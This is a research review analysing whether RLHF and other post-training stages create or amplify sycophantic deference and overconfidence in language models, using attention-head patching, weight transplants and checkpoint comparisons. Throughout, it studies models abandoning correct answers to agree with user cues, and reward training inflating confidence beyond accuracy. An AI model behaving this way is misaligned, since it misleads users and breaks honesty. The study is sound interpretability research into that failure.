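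Pretraining encourages a model to be well calibrated. If a continuation is correct 70% of the time in some kind of context, the average loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 0.70. In training on rewards, however, a model gets the highest average reward by always giving the answer most likely to be right, even if that answer is right only 70% of the time.

Developers often add a penalty, with a strength β, for moving away from the starting model. In theory, the best trade-off between the reward and the penalty for two possible answers is

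new odds = old odds × e^(difference in average reward / β)

Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.70 and the only alternative 0.30. Its preferred answer is right on 70% of such questions, but it has no information that distinguishes them from the rest. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the two answers earn average rewards of 0.70 and 0.30, a difference of 0.40. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e², or 7.4, raising them from 2.3 to about 17. The model now gives that answer a probability of about 0.95, although it is still right only 70% of the time. Some recent training runs, including those of Miahi and Belilovsky, omit the penalty, so in theory the probability would keep rising towards 1.

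This argument applies to RLHF, DPO and RLVR, since all three optimise for some form of reward. Real training stops well before the theoretical optimum, so the formula is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Separately, stated confidence could rise if a reward model scores assured wording more highly, because training would then favour high confidence ratings whether or not the token probabilities change.

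The behavioural evidence is consistent with this. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* cites 2023 research in which instruction-tuned models were overconfident and less well calibrated than base models. This comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of RLHF, and the models are old by current standards.

### Where the change in confidence could come from

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models. They were an obvious candidate because they can make a prediction sharper or flatter without changing which token ranks first. The study used output weights to identify ten entropy neurons in each version of three models. The base and post-trained versions shared eight to ten of the ten, and a measure based on the shared neurons' output weights differed by 2%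 or less on average.

That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison shows only that post-training didn't replace these neurons or greatly change what they write. It doesn't show how active they are, which depends on their input weights and on everything in earlier layers. If a neuron that flattens predictions had an activation of 9 in the base model and 3 in the tuned one, the tuned model would be more confident even with identical output weights. The study didn't measure activations or ablate any neurons.

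The increase in confidence might also come from stronger support for the preferred answer. Many components add to that answer's logit, and if each added slightly more, the gap between it and the other logits would grow. The larger true/false signal in Mistral is an example of how this might happen. The change would be distributed across components even if they all wrote along one direction.

A simpler possibility is that post-training changed the weights of the final normalisation step, which could scale every logit at once. This looks unlikely for reinforcement learning, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that normalisation weights hardly changed. SFT could still have altered them.

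Stated confidence probably needs its own explanation. Miao and Ungar found that the direction that controls confidence ratings in base Llama-3.1-8B also controls them in the instruction-tuned version. Post-training could therefore have raised the ratings by moving activations along an existing direction. But the tuned model might also have a circuit in its later layers that produces overconfidence and that the base model lacks, and finding a shared direction doesn't rule this out.

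Researchers could test these explanations by combining activations from two versions of a model. They would first measure token confidence and stated confidence on the same questions after pretraining, after SFT and after preference training. They could then run the final model with its entropy neurons fixed at their activations from an earlier version. If most of the added token confidence disappeared, the change would depend mainly on a few neurons, even though training had altered weights throughout the model. If little disappeared, researchers could repeat the test on attention heads and MLP layers, alone and in groups, to see whether a few of them produce the added confidence or many each contribute a little. Repeating each training stage with several seeds would show which changes that stage reliably causes.

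## Whether RLHF installs deference or adjusts an existing mechanism

People blame RLHF for deference mainly because the raters who compare responses may favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), the standard evidence for this, found that raters sometimes do. In 2025 OpenAI also attributed unwanted changes in its models' behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in post-training.

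Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward raises agreement. (They are not the Shapira and colleagues who studied in-context updating.) Suppose that every response to a user's false claim either agrees with it or corrects it, and that training uses the penalty described earlier, with strength β. In theory, the best trade-off then changes the agreement rate by

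change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / m

Here p is the agreement rate before training, m₁ is the average of e^(reward/β) over agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over correcting responses, and m is the average over all responses. Suppose a model agrees with false claims 10% of the time, agreeing responses get a reward of 0.6, correcting ones get 0.4, and β is 0.2. Training then raises the agreement rate by 13 points, to 23%. With the same rewards and β, a model that starts at 0.1% reaches only about 0.3%, so RLHF has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with false claims.

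When the penalty is strong, agreement rises if agreeing responses earn more reward on average. A few agreeing responses with very high rewards can raise it when the penalty is weak, even if the typical agreeing response earns less than a correction. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

This is a good argument that RLHF can raise deference, but it doesn't show that RLHF builds the mechanism. The formula concerns only how likely each response is, and many different networks could produce the same probabilities. It even allows RLHF to make answers depend on the user's opinion when they didn't before. Suppose a base model gives answers B and D 10% of the time each, whatever the user says. After the training in the example, it would give whichever of the two the user favours 23% of the time. Training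 might also produce those rates by strengthening heads that already carry the user's opinion. Only evidence from inside the model, before and after training, can show whether RLHF built a new mechanism or strengthened an existing one.

### Four kinds of cue and eight heads

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (*Many Biases, One Circuit*, 2026) collected this kind of evidence at several stages of training. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option. The cue was a user's suggested answer, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, or an earlier example that answered the same question incorrectly. Only the suggested answer is a user's opinion, so the study covers more than deference.

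The study counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cued option with it. It also measured susceptibility, or how much the cue raises the probability of the cued option.

To find the heads responsible, they took each head's output at the last token of the prompt without the cue and patched it into the prompt with the cue. They ranked the heads by how many flips each one reversed, then patched the top-ranked heads together on flips not used for the ranking. The table combines all four kinds of cue.

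| Model | Flips reversed with 8 heads | Flips reversed with 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of flips in the first three models. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because two of every ten test flips were also used to select the heads. Gupta and colleagues then ranked the heads in Llama and Gemma-2-9B using only three kinds of cue and tested them on the fourth. The heads still reversed 60% to 98% of flips, so at least some of them are shared across kinds of cue.

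The four cues may share heads because they all end with the model choosing an option. One of the most important heads in Llama is in the same position as the decision head that Sun and colleagues found in layer 17 of Llama 3. Two other important heads are in layer 15, before the layers where Chen and colleagues saw answer retrieval begin. The set therefore probably includes both heads that carry the cue and heads that select the answer, and a label-swap control would help separate them.

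The patching also doesn't show that any one head is necessary. In four of five models, replacing the best single head's output with its average lowered the flip rate by at most one point more than doing the same to a random head.

The heads matter much less when the question has no lettered options. On free-form trivia questions, patching them reversed 15.6% of flips in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets. In Llama it reversed 7.1%, barely more than the 5.4% for the best random set. Eight of the top ten opinion heads in Llama were still the same for trivia and multiple choice. These findings may be compatible because the heads that Gupta and colleagues patched came from multiple-choice flips, and some of them may specialise in option letters. Heads can also keep their rank while contributing less.

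The results were better when a user challenged a correct answer in a second message. Patching similar heads reversed 75% of the retractions in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama, although the Llama result missed the 50% target the researchers had set in advance.

### Base models in a format they can answer

Comparing a base model with its tuned version is difficult because they work best with different prompt formats. Four of the six base models in the study rarely answered correctly in chat format, which uses special markers for the user's and assistant's turns. If a model doesn't answer correctly without a cue, the cue can't make it abandon a correct answer, so the model looks immune to cues. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested both versions in plain text. The table shows the flip rate on questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue.

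| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat format, base | Chat format, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

In chat format, post-training seems to have greatly increased cue-following in four models. In plain text, the increase remains only in OLMo 2, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers scored the model's generated text instead of its letter probabilities. Post-training clearly didn't introduce cue-following in these models. But plain text is a poor guide to how much post-training changed the behaviour users see, because they talk to the tuned model in chat format.

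Other base models behave similarly. Gupta and colleagues cite *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026), in which base models gave in to simulated peer pressure at least as much as their tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons.

Chen and colleagues looked for the heads themselves in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. In a base model, "I" and "you" have no fixed referents, so they replaced the user's opinion with the statement "The answer is (B)." They used the same statement with the tuned model, but kept its chat format.

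| Measure | Early heads, which carry the opinion | Late heads, which retrieve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the top ten of both versions | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the tuned model's top ten, in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| The same heads, in the tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

A head's effect is the share of the difference between the two runs that patching it recovers. Post-training left answer retrieval almost unchanged and about doubled the effect of the opinion heads. The doubling is probably somewhat overestimated, because choosing the strongest heads in the tuned model favours heads whose measured effects were high there by chance. Across all the early heads, the fitted increase was about a third.

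The result also shows how deference could arise from pretraining. If "The answer is (B)" appears in an ordinary document, B is the best guess the next time "The answer is" appears, so a base model that repeats it is predicting text well. The same heads produce sycophantic agreement when people ask the model for the truth.

There is less evidence on the heads that register errors. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey) tested one base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Seven of its top 15 heads for agreement also ranked in the top 15 for judging a claim, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. This suggests that the overlap predates post-training, though it doesn't show that the base model uses those heads to resist a false claim.

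### Copied weights and 200 ordinary examples

If post-training had built cue-following into particular heads, restoring those heads' base-model weights should remove it. Gupta and colleagues tried this on the SFT version of Tulu-3-8B, an open model trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base. They copied the base model's query and output weights, which affect where a head attends and what it outputs, into six important heads. On questions where another tuned Llama model had changed its answer, the share of answers that followed the cue went from 80% to between 81% and 82%. In Gemma-2-2B, it fell only from 100% to between 95% and 99%. Copying a whole attention layer from the base model also made little difference.

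These results show that the changed weights of those heads don't account for the difference, but the change could be elsewhere, because a copied head still reads a residual stream that the tuned model's other layers produce. Copying in the opposite direction points to the early layers. Putting the first 12 layers of the SFT model into the base model raised the share of chat-format answers that followed the cue from 21% to 90%. Accuracy without the cue also rose, from 3% to 72%, so these layers mostly seem to make the chat format usable and aren't specific to deference.

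A small amount of training is enough to produce this effect. Tulu's developers used 939,000 examples for SFT, while Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, the resulting model followed the cue on 86% to 94% of prompts, compared with 80% for the full SFT model. Even training on 200 coding examples produced rates of 81% to 91%.

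The lightly trained models used many of the same heads. In models trained on the ordinary examples, patching the eight heads from Meta's tuned version of Llama reversed 54% to 73% of flips, while patching random sets of heads reversed at most 3%. In models trained on code, patching the same eight heads reversed 37% to 58%.

The base model can also start following cues in chat format without a change to its weights. Gupta and colleagues placed eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question. They tested 41 questions that the model answered correctly in both conditions, though these were variants of only 11 underlying questions. The model flipped its answer in 46% of cases with the dialogue turns, but never when the same text appeared without the user and assistant roles. In a larger set, patching six heads reversed 53% of the flips that the turns caused. This is the best evidence in the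 study that the mechanism already works in the base model, because these heads had received no training after pretraining.

An equally small change to the activations also made the base model follow the cue more often. The change was the average difference between the SFT and base models' layer 12 activations on prompts without cues, added to the base model at the last token. With this change, the base model followed the cue on 87% of prompts, compared with 78% for the SFT model and 18% for the base model with a random direction added. It still answered only 40% of questions correctly without the cue, so a single direction didn't reproduce everything SFT had done.

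A chat model may have written some of the example replies, and those replies could carry over its habits. The coding examples make this less likely to explain most of the effect.

### From DPO to the last training stage

Gupta and colleagues then compared five pairs of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 checkpoints from before and after the last stage of post-training. That stage is RLVR, so the results aren't direct evidence about RLHF. They tested each pair on up to four sets of questions. Susceptibility rose in 12 of the 13 tests, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

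| Model | Change in susceptibility, mild suggested answers |
|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | +0.075 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +0.074 |
| OLMo-2-13B | +0.015 |
| OLMo-2-32B | +0.031 |
| Tulu-3-70B | −0.001 |

A change of 0.075 means the cue now raises the probability of the wrong option by 7.5 percentage points more than it did before. Only the 70B result didn't rise, but this is weak evidence that RLVR has no effect in large models, because the 70B model's update was 45 times smaller than the 8B model's relative to the size of the weights.

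The 13 tests are less independent than they look, because they involve only five pairs of models from two related training pipelines. Each pair also comes from a single training run, and another run of the same stage might have changed susceptibility by a different amount.

Surprisingly, a training stage that rewards correct answers makes models easier to mislead, even though no rater's preference for agreement was involved. The stage may teach models to use whatever the prompt contains. In Gemma-2-2B, reducing attention to the cue to a tenth of its normal strength removed 75% of the extra flips caused by a wrong cue, but also 76% of the accuracy gained from a correct one. A model that responds more strongly to wrong cues may therefore also make better use of correct ones.

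Falling confidence doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers measured confidence as the correct answer's lead when there was no cue, and no change in it remained significant after correction. When they steered models along a confidence direction in 13 settings, higher confidence went with fewer flips in seven and more in six. This mixed result is surprising because a larger lead should take a larger push to overturn, unless steering also changed the push.

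### Swapping attention between checkpoints

To find where the last stage had its effect, Gupta and colleagues ran one checkpoint with the attention weights that the other produced on the same prompt. They did this for every head in six neighbouring middle layers, and left everything else unchanged. They scored each swap as

share moved = (susceptibility after swap − own susceptibility) / (other checkpoint's − own)

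If susceptibility is 0.40 in the DPO checkpoint and 0.46 in the final one, and swapping in the final checkpoint's attention raises the DPO checkpoint to 0.44, the swap has moved two thirds of the difference. In the experiments with suggested answers, swaps moved 72% and 73% of the difference in Tulu-3-8B, depending on which checkpoint received the attention, and 61% and 62% in OLMo-2-7B. The models still answered questions without a cue correctly.

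The researchers had required in advance that the six layers move more than twice as much as any control set of layers. Tulu failed this test. Some of its random control sets included layer 17, which contains the main answer-selecting head, and those sets moved 63% to 74%. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets without this layer for each model, and none moved as much as 30%. The new controls are useful, but the researchers chose what to exclude after seeing results on the same questions. The original twofold requirement is one of 13 advance criteria that the paper lists as unmet.

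Layer 17 alone moved 64% to 68% of the difference in Tulu, and together with the six middle layers it moved 88% to 89%. The effects of layer 17 and the middle layers overlap, which is consistent with the middle layers acting partly through layer 17.

The effect is localised by layer, but six layers of Tulu contain 192 of its 1,024 heads. When the researchers adjusted only the attention of three heads that often attend to the cued letter, Tulu's behaviour didn't move towards the other checkpoint's, and OLMo's moved 36% to 37% of the way. No experiment has yet shown that a handful of heads accounts for the change from this stage.

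The swap also doesn't show which weights changed. Attention in the middle layers depends on the outputs of all earlier layers, and reinforcement learning slightly changes nearly every matrix. Together, those small changes could alter where these heads attend.

### Comparisons between finished models

Pandey uses larger models to argue that post-training changes deference without removing the heads that detect errors. Agreement with false claims fell from 39% in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% in Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's update of that model. The number of top-ranked heads shared by agreeing and judging fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72.

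These counts don't quite show that the same heads remain in Llama 3.3. Each count is an overlap between two tasks inside one model, so the 51 heads in Llama 3.3 needn't be among the 57 in Llama 3.1. The evidence that Llama 3.3 still relies on an error signal is better, because removing the agreement direction raised agreement more in Llama 3.3 than in Llama 3.1. The increase was also larger as a share of the maximum possible increase (28% in Llama 3.3 and 17% in Llama 3.1).

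Pandey calls this update a natural experiment on RLHF and says post-training is the only difference between the models. But post-training has several stages, each with its own data, and an update can change more than one of them. The comparison therefore can't show that RLHF caused the drop. It also can't show whether RLHF installed deference, because both models had been through post-training.

The same caution applies to Zephyr-7B, which another team made from Mistral-7B with SFT and DPO. Its agreement rate was 3.6 times as high as Mistral's, while the correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.848. Post-training coincided with much less deference in Llama and much more in Zephyr, although both models kept a similar overlap between the heads used for the two tasks.

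Pandey's own DPO experiment is better controlled. Each trivia question had two training pairs, one in which the preferred response corrected a wrong user and one in which it agreed with a right user, so the model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. A sham version used the same prompts but picked the preferred response at random. The table shows the rate of agreement with false claims and the accuracy (AUROC) of a probe trained on agreement prompts and tested on telling true statements from false ones.

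| Model | Agreement before | Agreement after DPO | Probe before | Probe after DPO | Probe after sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28% | 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 52% | 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

The changes in probe accuracy were within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. Preference training can therefore greatly reduce deference without removing the information a probe uses to detect whether a claim is wrong. This doesn't show what happened to the heads that carry the user's opinion. DPO could have disabled them completely without affecting the probe, which detects only errors.

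Together with the Zephyr result, this experiment also suggests that preference training has no fixed effect on deference. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, the direction of the effect depends on which responses earn higher rewards, and Pandey rewarded correction here.

### What a claim of installation has to show

The next table sets out the evidence that would support a claim that a training stage installed a mechanism.

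| Evidence for installation | Alternative it excludes | Difficulty if the mechanism is distributed |
|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the behaviour in a format it can answer | Pretraining produced the mechanism | All the parts may exist already, but be too weak to change an answer |
| The mechanism appears between the checkpoints just before and just after the stage | Another stage produced it | The change in each part may be smaller than the variation between runs |
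| Moving the changed weights into the earlier checkpoint also moves the behaviour, while moving a matched set of other weights does not | The weights changed for some unrelated reason | Moving a few parts does little, and moving many disrupts the model |
| Similar training without the supposed cause doesn't produce the mechanism | Any training of this kind would produce it | Two runs may reach the same behaviour through different parts |
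| Removing the new parts together returns the behaviour to its earlier level | Older parts already produced it | Researchers have to find every copy, and large removals do general damage |
| The result recurs with several training recipes | One developer's data or settings produced it | Each recipe may spread the change differently, so lists of parts won't match |

Null results can also mislead. A base model that shows no deference may be unable to process the prompt, as happened with the chat format. If transplanting six attention heads changes nothing, the mechanism may predate RLHF, or RLHF may have changed many other parts of the model instead.

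The invented model P shows why comparing checkpoints is hard. Each of its hundred heads contributes 0.014 to the push towards the user's answer. Suppose RLHF raised each contribution to 0.017, and that each contribution varies independently by about 0.005 between repeated runs. The change of 0.003 in any one head would be smaller than that variation, so a researcher who compared heads one at a time would miss it. But the total would rise by 0.3 and vary by only 0.005 × √100, or 0.05, so the change would be clear in the heads' combined effect. Researchers should therefore test groups of parts or the direction they share, as well as single heads.

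### One claim against the list

One claim is that RLHF installed the mechanism that makes Tulu-3-8B give up correct multiple-choice answers when the prompt contains a cue. For both Tulu and OLMo 2, DPO has to serve as a proxy for RLHF.

The model showed deference before DPO, which contradicts the claim that RLHF installs it. On a set of questions that Gupta and colleagues fixed before running any model, the base version flipped on 77% of those it could answer in plain text. The SFT version, which had no preference training, flipped on 63% of those it could answer in chat format. The two versions were able to answer different sets of questions, so these figures don't measure how much SFT changed the behaviour.

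The available checkpoint tests begin after DPO, so they can't show what DPO added. They show that RLVR raised susceptibility, and the attention swap gives fairly good evidence of where that increase passes through the network. The transplants compared the base and SFT versions, so they don't test DPO either. Researchers would have to move weights between the SFT and DPO versions to test it.

SFT on about 200 ordinary examples was enough to produce cue-following in chat format, with no preference training and no cues in the data. This is strong evidence against the view that RLHF installs deference. Eight dialogue turns in the prompt had part of the same effect, which also weakens the claim that SFT installed the mechanism.

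The joint-removal result is less conclusive. Patching the eight heads together removed 54% to 73% of flips in the models trained on ordinary examples, leaving 27% to 46%. The remaining flips might depend on weaker heads also present in the base model, or on something that fine-tuning added. Measuring a concentration curve for the remaining heads in both the base and tuned models would help decide between these explanations.

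The post-training recipe also has a large effect on how strongly a model follows cues, even when the heads that follow them come from pretraining. Meta's tuned model and Tulu both started from the Llama-3.1-8B base, but Meta's was less susceptible by about 0.15, twice the increase that RLVR produced in Tulu on mild suggested answers.
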